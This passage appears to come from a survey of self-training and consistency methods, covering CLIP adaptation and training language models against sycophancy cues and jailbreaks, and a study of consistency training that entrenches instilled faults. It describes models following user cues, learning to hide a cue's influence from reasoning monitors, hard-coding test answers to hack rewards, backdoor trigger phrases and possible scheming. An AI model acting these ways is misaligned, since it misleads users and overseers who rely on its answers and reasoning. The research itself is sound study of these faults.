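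Other work starts from CLIP, which can classify images from the class names, without labelled examples. *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares adaptation methods on ImageNet and four variants, including ImageNet-A and a set of sketches, and every method improved on unmodified CLIP. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) reports larger gains where CLIP starts out weak. Its consistency-based method raised accuracy from 44.4% to 57.7% on textures and from 18.9% to 22.9% on types of aircraft. CLIP can also help adapt a separate model trained on labelled source data. The method in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) did this and beat plain CLIP on every task. It also beat a weighted average of the two models' predictions.

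Entropy minimisation suits CLIP less well. In *CLIPTTA*, Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues (2025) argue that it conflicts with the way CLIP learned to match images with text, and that it can make pseudo-labels drift or collapse into a few classes. They replace entropy minimisation with a loss closer to CLIP's original training.

Class proportions remain a problem too. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when only some of the possible classes are present, as in satellite images of a single area. TransCLIP, an existing method, treats each class as a cloud of points in CLIP's feature space and alternates between assigning images to clouds and re-estimating the clouds from their images. This is close to self-training, with the assignments as pseudo-labels. Such methods tend to favour classes of equal size, so they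 can assign images to classes that aren't present. The table gives average accuracy on 11 datasets.

| Classes present | CLIP | TransCLIP | StatA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, whole dataset at once | 65.2% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| 50 to 100, in batches of 1,000 | 65.2% | 64.4% | 69.0% |
| 5 to 25, in batches of 1,000 | 65.2% | 56.5% | 69.7% |
| 1 to 4, in batches of 64 | 65.2% | 38.9% | 70.4% |

Zanella and colleagues' own method, StatA, keeps each class tied to its name. If $n_k$ images currently belong to class $k$, $v_k$ is the average of their features and $t_k$ is CLIP's representation of the class name, the centre of the class becomes

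$$\mu_k = \frac{n_k}{n_k+1}\,v_k + \frac{1}{n_k+1}\,t_k .$$

If no images are assigned to a class, its centre stays at the position set by the class name. One image moves the centre halfway to that image, and the average of nine images gets 90% of the weight. A few wrong assignments can still pull an absent class's centre away from that starting position, and StatA didn't help on every dataset. On satellite images in batches of 64, with the number of classes drawn from the range 5 to 25, its accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 48.3% for unmodified CLIP.

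## Training language models to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt

If a user adds "I think it's B" to a multiple-choice question, a language model may answer B when it would otherwise have chosen A. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. The user's guess acts as a spurious feature because the model follows it even when the guess is wrong. Since 2024, researchers have used a method much like FixMatch to train language models to ignore such cues.

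### A cue as an augmentation

*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, treats sycophancy as a failure of invariance. If $x$ is a prompt, $g$ adds a user's opinion to it and $f$ gives the model's answer, the model should satisfy

$$f(g(x)) = f(x).$$

FixMatch trains for the same property with photographs and distortions, and its parts have close counterparts here:

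| FixMatch | Training against cues |
|---|---|
| Weakly augmented photograph | Prompt without the cue (clean prompt) |
| Strongly augmented photograph | The same prompt with the cue |
| Pseudo-label from the weak copy | The model's answer to the clean prompt |
| Confidence threshold | Usually none |
| New pseudo-labels at every step | Usually one set, generated before training |

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) name UDA and SimSiam as forerunners of their work.

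Adding a cue to a prompt is only partly analogous to masking part of an image. A mask hides part of the image, so the network may have to learn a second feature to recognise the object. A cue leaves the whole question visible, so the model can give the answer it would give without the cue just by disregarding the extra text. FixMatch also masks squares at random, regardless of what they contain, whereas here a designer chooses the misleading feature and writes it into the training data. The method therefore trains the model to ignore a known spurious feature and does not discover new ones.

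### Matching the answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The model first answers each question without a cue, often writing out its reasoning step by step (a chain of thought). A program then adds a cue for a randomly chosen option, and ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to give its earlier answer, reasoning included, to the new prompt. If $\tilde x$ is the prompt with the cue and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens (words or parts of words) of the clean answer, the loss is

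$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, \tilde x).$$

In one example, GPT-3.5 answered a question about an oil spill. Without a cue, it reasoned that oil spills typically reduce the supply of nutrients, which supported option A. With a cue for option B, it argued that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients on balance, and it didn't mention the cue. BCT pairs the prompt containing the cue with the argument GPT-3.5 gave without the cue and the answer A.

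As in FixMatch, the loss is large mainly where the augmentation has made the pseudo-label less likely, so most of the training signal comes from the cue's effect. BCT doesn't require knowing whether A is right, but if A is wrong, it trains the model to keep giving that answer.

The program picks the option at random, so the cue is sometimes correct. Chua and colleagues wanted the answers to be unrelated to the cue, because a model trained on cues that were always wrong could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' theory, self-training makes a model stop using colour when colour is independent of the class.

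The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10,000 examples in which a user suggests an answer, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions and the model's own responses. They trained a control model on clean prompts and clean answers, which is plain self-training. They tested the models on new question sets and eight kinds of cue absent from the training data. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, it shows how often the answer changed.

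| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Self-training | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Earlier example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside the right answers in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

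BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and that of the untrained ones by 37% on average, so training on a known cue can weaken some that the designer didn't include. These results came from training on 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion. When Chua and colleagues used a single wording, the average reduction on untrained cues was only 20%.

BCT does not extend to the order of the answer options, because it needs a prompt without the cue and a list of options always has some order. Training on flipped photographs has the same problem, because flipping keeps the background. BCT also did not make the model more consistent across paraphrases of the same question.

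The model's other abilities declined only slightly. Accuracy on clean prompts was 61.5%, compared with 62.9% for GPT-3.5 and 61.1% for the control, so the loss probably comes from fine-tuning in general. The model's instruction-following score hardly changed. But its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require it to attend to the user's text and repeat the mistakes in it.

### Matching the internal activations

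Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether it would work better to match the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer produces for each token. They first tested the idea without any training. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a clean prompt, saved its activations and substituted them while the model processed the same prompt with a cue. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Substituting only one layer's activations gave 65%.

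Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches the model to produce these activations by itself. Let $h_{t,l}(x)$ be the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$ of the model in training, and $h^0_{t,l}(x)$ those of the original model. The loss is

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\bigl\lVert h_{t,l}(\tilde x) - h^0_{t,l}(x)\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

The average covers only the tokens that both versions of the prompt share at the end, because training on all positions was unstable. ACT uses no answers, so it resembles SimSiam more than FixMatch.

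They compared both methods with two alternatives. One, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to prefer its clean answer to the one it gives with the cue. The other fine-tunes the model on answers that Chua and colleagues had generated with the much older GPT-3.5. Each cell gives the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, followed by its accuracy on clean questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

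| Model | Untrained | GPT-3.5's answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% / 61% | 62% / 53% | 72% / 61% | 64% / 59% | 62% / 62% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% / 81% | 73% / 80% | 73% / 83% | 80% / 83% | 80% / 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% / 90% | 81% / 66% | 73% / 90% | 87% / 88% | 89% / 89% |

ACT and BCT did about equally well. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest model, had little sycophancy to remove, and BCT gained only three points. Training the same model on GPT-3.5's answers lowered its accuracy by 24 points, which is a strong reason to take the pseudo-labels from the model itself.

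Irpan and colleagues also applied both methods to jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around a model's refusal. Here the clean prompt is the bare request and the pseudo-label is a refusal. BCT reduced the average success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash across two benchmarks from 57.5% to 5.7%, and ACT reduced it to 38.1%. BCT also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. After BCT, the model answered 75.5% of these, compared with 93.8% before training and 88.3% after ACT. These figures come from two small sets with fewer than 200 harmless requests in all. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training data would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

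The jailbreak data included only requests that the model refused when the jailbreak text was removed. This filter serves a similar purpose to FixMatch's confidence threshold, but it checks whether the model's answer to the clean prompt is acceptable, not whether the model is confident. Without such a check, the model could learn to be consistently unsafe. Later experiments found that consistency training can make existing faults worse.

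### Losing the cue or hiding it

BCT trains the model on answers to clean prompts, which never mention the cue because the prompts don't contain one. It therefore penalises the model for writing "the user thinks it's B, but" as well as for answering B. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, suspected that a model could learn to stop mentioning a cue while still following it. People who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would then lose a useful warning sign.

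The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B to ignore one cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on very hard questions with that cue and five others. To check whether the models were hiding a cue's influence, they took only the questions on which adding the cue switched the answer to the suggested option, and counted how often the response referred to the cue in any way. After bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), both models referred to the cue much less often, both for the trained cue and on average across the other five. A control trained on clean prompts showed no such drop.

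Part of the fall in mentions could be a side effect of the measure. The models' answers vary between attempts, so some switches happen by chance, and a model has no reason to mention a cue that didn't affect it. If BCT removes switches caused by the cue, chance switches make up a larger share of those that remain. But mentions also fell on GPT-OSS 20B, where BCT didn't reduce the average number of switches for untrained cues, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Chua and colleagues would have struggled to notice the problem, because GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in only 4% of the cases they checked where it had followed one.

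Imran and colleagues' alternative, rate matching consistency training (RMCT), leaves the wording free and trains only on how often the model gives the suggested answer. For each question, the model answers the clean prompt and the prompt with the cue 128 times each. Let $p$ be the share of answers that match the cue when it is present and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share when it is absent. With $T_i = 1$ if answer $i$ matches the cue and 0 otherwise, the reward for an answer to the prompt with the cue is

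$$r_i = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T_i - p).$$

Suppose the model picks the option a cue suggests 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. Each answer that follows the cue gets a reward of $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$, and each of the others gets $0.35 \times 0.4 = 0.14$. Reinforcement learning then makes the other answers more likely. The rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge, regardless of what the model writes about the cue. RMCT measures both rates on the current model, so its target can change during training, like FixMatch's pseudo-labels and unlike BCT's fixed targets.

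BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue more than RMCT did. On the untrained cues, the two methods worked equally well with Llama, but only RMCT helped with GPT-OSS 20B. RMCT didn't significantly reduce mentions of any untrained cue in either model, though GPT-OSS 20B did mention the trained cue less. RMCT needed only 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT, but it took more computing time because those 64 questions required 16,384 sampled answers.

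RMCT also doesn't strictly need a clean prompt, because it can pull the rates for several versions of a prompt towards their average. In principle, this would let it handle cues like the order of the options, but Imran and colleagues haven't tested this.

### Grading the model's own answers

Another objection is that BCT teaches a model to reproduce particular texts. During training, the model always continues a supplied clean answer, but in use it continues its own words, which may have started to follow the cue. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that models trained this way memorise surface forms, generalise poorly and lose other abilities.

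In their method, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the student answers the prompt with the cue in its own words. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the clean prompt and grades the student's answer token by token. For token $y_t$ the penalty is

$$\delta_t = \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, \tilde x) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, x).$$

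If the student gives the token "C" a probability of 0.6 because the user suggested it, and the teacher gives it 0.1, the penalty is $\log 6 = 1.79$ and training makes "C" less likely. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the penalty is $-0.98$ and training makes the token more likely. The average of this penalty over the student's answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

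Across three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. The two methods differed more in their side effects. On GPT-OSS 20B, BCT against sycophancy lowered scores on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following by 15 to 35 points, while OPCT kept them within about 7 points of the original. Neither Chua and colleagues nor Irpan and colleagues found such large losses, and Han and colleagues don't report mixing ordinary instructions into their BCT training data, so the comparison may overstate OPCT's advantage.

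In one selected example, a prompt about risk factors for lung cancer attributed a wrong answer to "a leading expert". The BCT-trained model recalled the relevant study and identified the right option, but then chose the expert's answer. It did mention the cue, so BCT doesn't always make a model hide it. The OPCT-trained model relied on the study and gave the right answer.

BCT and OPCT resisted a fixed set of jailbreaks about equally well. When Han and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, OPCT still resisted about 99% of attacks or more. Their paper gives conflicting figures for BCT, 87% in the abstract and an average of about 95% in the results, so the size of OPCT's advantage is uncertain. All the sycophancy cues, in training and testing, were statements in favour of a wrong answer. The experiments show that OPCT works on new questions and wordings,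 but they did not test whether it transfers to other kinds of cue, which BCT did in Chua and colleagues' tests.

### Other failures, other layers

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, treat the choice of cue and the choice of what to match as separate decisions. They add two methods that, like ACT, match the model's internals. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches how much each part of the model attends to each earlier token, and MLPCT matches activations inside the layers' feed-forward blocks. Both did better than BCT against sycophancy, averaged over five models.

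They then tried four failures that involve more than one misleading remark:

- **Borrowed personas.** A series of harmless biographical facts can lead a model to answer as a historical villain. After training on one such figure, BCT eliminated this for all 44 personas tested. MLPCT did too, but it also made the model worse at responding to harmless personas.
- **Supplied openings.** An attacker writes the first words of the model's own reply so that it continues in the same vein. BCT reduced the effect to zero, and the internal methods did nothing useful.
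- **Frustration.** After many rejections in a row, Gemma 3 27B wrote replies that resembled distress. BCT almost eliminated these, while all three internal methods made them more common.
- **Trigger phrases.** Some fine-tuned models misbehave only when a phrase from their training returns. BCT brought this misbehaviour close to zero, including for paraphrases of the phrase.

The result for supplied openings arises because a model reads from left to right, so text at the start of its reply can't change the activations of the prompt before it. Those activations are the same with or without the opening, so the internal methods have nothing to train on. Gautam and colleagues recommend internal methods when a wrapper surrounds an otherwise unchanged prompt, and BCT when the failure develops over the course of a reply or conversation.

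Training against one failure also affected others. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) on jailbreaks reduced sycophancy, but BCT on frustration made the model worse at refusing harmful requests. The model may have learned to stay calm and keep helping, even when a request was dangerous. Models can thus learn to treat more cues as irrelevant than the designer intended.

### Correct cues lose their influence too

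Most of these tests used only cues that pointed to a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every suggestion would get a perfect score. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, 2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same 1,213 questions, and also tested them with correct cues. With all four methods, a correct suggestion lost about as much influence as a wrong one on questions that a model got wrong by itself.

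This is unsurprising, because a model that completely ignores the cue minimises all of the loss functions. Doing better is also hard, because a model that doesn't know the answer has little evidence about whether the user does. Gupta and colleagues tried to teach models to tell correct cues from wrong ones by using the true answers to correct BCT's targets whenever the cue was right. This mostly weakened BCT's effect for both kinds of cue.

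The position of the cue also mattered. Training had always put it before the question. When it came at the very end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence, and BCT made Llama slightly more susceptible to it. ACT's loss covers only the text after the cue, which may partly explain its weakness there. Chua and colleagues had varied the cue's position in their own data. When Gupta and colleagues did the same, BCT also worked for cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama this halved the benefit for cues at the beginning.

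On Gemma, the RMCT-trained model answered D to 54% of questions without any cue. A model that strongly prefers D appears to resist suggestions of A, B and C, so its score can overstate its resistance to cues. A stricter count removed most of RMCT's apparent advantage for cues placed after the options.

Gupta and colleagues also tested a small group of attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another, which they had previously found to pass the cue on to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the cue-induced errors that remained after training, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers. Training had therefore reduced the effect of this pathway without removing it, unlike in Chen and colleagues' theory of the coloured digits, where the weight on colour goes to zero.

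*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on data in which cues are equally likely to support a correct or an incorrect answer. It penalises the model for following incorrect cues but does not reward it for agreement. On Qwen3 4B, accuracy improved when cues were misleading and was maintained when they were correct. Training on claims about what most people believe also made the model more resistant to appeals to authority. Unlike BCT and its successors, the method requires correct answers to construct the training data.

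## Consistency training on 108 models with known faults

Training a model to ignore cues uses the model's own answers as targets, so those answers need to be acceptable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested what happens when they are not. They gave language models a known fault, trained them to be more consistent and then measured the fault again. Some faults usually shrank, but sycophancy usually did not, and often grew. Reliance on a spurious feature in restaurant reviews was as likely to shrink as not.

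### Instil a fault, label, retrain

In the first phase, Africa and Mani fine-tuned an open model on examples of one fault. They used five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, each trained with five random seeds, and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, each trained once. Repeating this for each of four faults produced 108 faulty models. In the second phase, each faulty model answered new prompts, and a consistency method turned its answers into pseudo-labels. In the third phase, Africa and Mani fine-tuned the model on these pseudo-labels.

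Five of the seven methods generate labels in this way:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding produces three answers with different search procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model prefers.
- Multi-view consistency keeps the model's direct answer only if it agrees with the model's step-by-step answer or its answer in a structured format.
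- Self-refinement asks the model to improve its own draft and keeps the revision.
- Self-rewarding asks the model to score its answer from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of the answer.

The other two are activation matching (ACT) and output matching (BCT), which train the model to respond to a prompt that contains a cue as it does to the same prompt without the cue.

Two of the faults begin with training on a narrow task, whose effects then spread to other behaviour. The reward-hacking models learned to get high scores without doing the task properly, for example by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests. The emergent-misalignment models learned to give subtly risky financial advice, which can lead a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

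For sycophancy, the models saw about 20 problems on greatest common divisors in which the user suggested the right answer and the model confirmed it. The labels couldn't distinguish checking the arithmetic from agreeing with the user, because both fit every example. When users later suggested wrong answers, the models agreed 78% of the time on average. The fourth fault is a spurious correlation.

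Because the changes varied so much, Africa and Mani mainly measure the share of runs in which the fault shrank. A share of about half would mean no systematic effect. The measure ignores the size of the change and counts a run with no change the same as one in which the fault grew.

### Which faults shrank

The table gives the number of runs in which each fault shrank. The figures in brackets are average changes in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

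| Fault | All seven methods | Five labelling methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 115 of 160 | 77 of 120 | 19 of 20 (−17.2) | 19 of 20 (−17.5) |
| Reward hacking | 111 of 175 | 72 of 135 | 20 of 20 (−55.2) | 19 of 20 (−48.5) |
| Spurious correlation | 86 of 173 | 66 of 133 | 6 of 20 (+9.5) | 14 of 20 (−13.2) |
| Sycophancy | 43 of 174 | 34 of 134 | 2 of 20 (+18.8) | 7 of 20 (+10.0) |

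Consistency training reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking in most runs, but reduced sycophancy in only a quarter. The result for reward hacking depended heavily on the labelling method. Diverse decoding and self-refinement each reduced it in 20 of 27 runs, while the other three methods each did so in only 10 or 11 of 27.

The largest improvements came from ACT and BCT, but the models trained with these methods had also lost most of their general knowledge. They averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, a four-option test on which guessing gives 25%, while models trained with the labelling methods averaged about 52%. The ACT and BCT models may be unable to carry out a hack, whatever they have learned about hacking. Irpan and colleagues found almost no loss on the same test, so the damage probably comes from how this study applied the methods or from the models it started with.

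Reducing one fault didn't make a model safer in general. The average compliance score on a separate benchmark of harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

### Restaurant reviews

For the spurious correlation, the models learned to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Africa and Mani kept only positive reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance and negative reviews that did not, so mentioning ambiance always predicted a good rating. The first phase used 2,019 of these reviews. The test set had 4,279 reviews in which the link was reversed. Before consistency training, the models' ratings followed the misleading pattern on 40% of them.

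The labelling methods reduced this in 66 of 133 runs, almost exactly half. ACT increased the models' reliance on ambiance by 9.5 points on average, and BCT reduced it by 13.2 points. Neither result is statistically significant. If a method were equally likely to increase or reduce reliance, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time.

The design did little to make the models drop the feature. Only the test set reversed the link between ambiance and sentiment. The reviews for the second phase presumably came from the unused half of the training set, where the two always agreed, so a pseudo-label based on ambiance would have been just as accurate as one based on the reviewer's opinion. In Chen and colleagues' theory, self-training removes a spurious feature because the unlabelled data break the correlation. Changing the answer format doesn't help either, because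 the review still mentions ambiance. The experiment therefore shows that consistency alone doesn't reliably remove a spurious feature, but it didn't test the effect of unlabelled counterexamples.

The results were evenly split overall but differed by model size. The labelling methods reduced the fault in 57 of 123 runs on the smaller models but in 9 of 10 on the 70-billion-parameter models, by 25.5 points on average. Larger models may judge sentiment better from the start, and a better starting model can reverse the effect of self-training, as it did for the coloured digits. But the ten runs involve only two faulty models, so they are weak evidence that size matters.

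### Does choosing the best answer spread the fault?

Africa and Mani first looked for an explanation in how a method chooses among candidate answers. Suppose a model draws $k$ independent answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ shows the fault. Their proposition is that if $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and its probability of being faulty never falls as $k$ grows. If $\eta$ never rises, the reverse holds.

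The proof uses the fact that the best of $k$ scores tends to be higher than a single score. The chance that all $k$ scores are at most $t$ is

$$P(S_{\max} \le t) = P(S \le t)^k,$$

which can only shrink as $k$ grows. The chosen answer is faulty with probability $\mathbb{E}[\eta(S_{\max})]$, so moving the scores upwards raises this probability if $\eta$ is increasing.

For example, suppose half the answers have a high score and half a low one. Suppose also that 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are faulty, so a random answer is faulty 50% of the time. Out of three answers, at least one has a high score with probability 7/8, so the chosen one is faulty with probability $0.875 \times 0.6 + 0.125 \times 0.4 = 57.5\%$. If both kinds of answer were faulty equally often, choosing by score would not change how often the chosen answer is faulty.

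When Africa and Mani measured $\eta$, most of the curves were nearly flat, varying by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores. Selection should therefore have had little effect, yet the fault rates often changed a lot. Africa and Mani also varied the number of candidates, $k$, for reward hacking on Llama 3.1 8B. With a single candidate, and so no selection, the reported reductions were 17.1 points for self-confidence, 14.6 for diverse decoding and 22.0 for self-rewarding. With 16 candidates, the reductions were 9.8, 9.8 and 7.3 points, respectively.

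They conclude that the main cause is probably a shift in the training distribution. On this account, the prompts and the style of the pseudo-labels matter more than which candidate a method picks. They define the shift as the average divergence between the distribution $Q$ of pseudo-labels and the faulty model's own distribution $P$:

$$\Delta_{\text{dist}} = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid x))\bigr].$$

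The evidence for this is mostly indirect, and it rules out selection more convincingly than it establishes the alternative. With self-confidence and one candidate, the pseudo-label is close to an ordinary sample from the model. The shift under this definition should therefore be small, but the reduction was large. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours the model's more probable answers, may explain some of the reduction.

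Changing the source of the labels did affect the results. When a similar-sized Llama model without the fault supplied half of the labels, the reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5 to 39.0 points. When a 70-billion-parameter model supplied half, the reduction fell from 24.9 to 2.4 points. The 19.5 and 24.9 figures describe the same condition, so chance alone can produce a difference of about 5 points. The figures are also safer as comparisons than as absolute changes, because the paper gives a starting rate of 22.8% for these runs, which can't fall by 39 points.

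A control experiment separates the effect of consistency from that of plain self-training. In greedy self-training, the model answers each prompt once, choosing the most probable token at every step, and then trains on all of these answers. This reduced reward hacking in 14 of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 16 of 20, about as often as many of the consistency methods did. Training on the model's own outputs seems enough to weaken these two faults.

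The control lowered the average sycophancy rate by 0.7 points, while the labelling methods raised it by about 4. Africa and Mani infer that the increase comes from selecting or revising answers. The difference is small by their main measure, with sycophancy shrinking in 30% of control runs and 25% of runs with the labelling methods. The best evidence for their inference comes from multi-view consistency, which, like the control, uses the most probable token at every step, but discards answers that disagree across formats. On matched runs, it raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the control. No other method differed significantly from the control on sycophancy.

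Selection by an outside model gave a similar pattern. Africa and Mani chose among the faulty model's candidate answers using a separate reward model trained to score answer quality, a common step in commercial training. Reward hacking decreased in 13 of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 15, but sycophancy decreased in only 2.

### Stable and brittle faults

Africa and Mani's broader explanation is that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same across samples and prompts, and weakens behaviour that varies. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise. Reward hacks varied with the task. Some answers repeated a question to inflate a count, and others guessed at the test cases. When an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model labelled the same prompts, their labels diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

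That comparison is between two models, though, while the explanation concerns how one model behaves when its prompt or sampling changes. Results on the largest models, which have 70 billion parameters, also complicate the explanation, because reward hacking shrank in none of ten runs and rose by 23.0 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the fault stable. To test this, researchers would have to measure a fault's stability and then use it to predict the effect of training.

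The sycophancy results seem to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with the same two matching methods. Africa and Mani point out that Irpan and colleagues started from ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the targets could contain the fault. This can't be the whole explanation, because the clean prompt in their example asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion to agree with. Loss of ability may also have contributed, since a model that can no longer do the arithmetic has little basis for correcting the user.

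Results also depended on earlier training. With the labelling methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but barely changed in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani therefore recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing for faults again afterwards.

All four faults were artificial, and faults that arise in ordinary training may respond differently. Language models judged many of the answers, which adds some error. The study didn't test scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. Africa and Mani expect scheming to be a coherent fault, so under their explanation, consistency training could strengthen it.

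### Rewarding the majority answer

Self-training can supply rewards as well as labels. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each question many times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The method performed nearly as well as training on the true answers.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports the same early success with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. On a set of 17,398 competition problems, however, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The collapsed model earned the full reward by writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

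He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the process for a single question. If the majority answer has probability $p$, one update can raise it to at most

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. With $\beta = 1$, an answer at 40% can reach 64% after one update and 83% after two, whether or not it is correct. He and colleagues prove that its probability converges to 1 as long as it remains the majority answer and each update raises its probability. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence, only 3 changed between right and wrong.

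Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Even training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong improved accuracy on other problems. He and colleagues think a small set changes the model only locally. The starting model also matters. In Rahman, Shen and colleagues' *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the majority reward initially helped only a model specialised in mathematics, while a general model improved on science questions for a time and collapsed after 500 steps. A Llama model that had failed improved when the researchers trained it on written-out reasoning beforehand.

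Accuracy can also stop improving without collapsing. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement among a model's answers quickly reached its maximum, and accuracy levelled off around step 125.

One remedy is to reward rare answers so that the model keeps producing alternatives. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, found that such a bonus prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but made a single sampled answer less likely to be right. They also prove, for a simplified model, that a bonus which treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so it can't correct a wrong majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that identifying a wrong majority generally requires supervision from outside the model.
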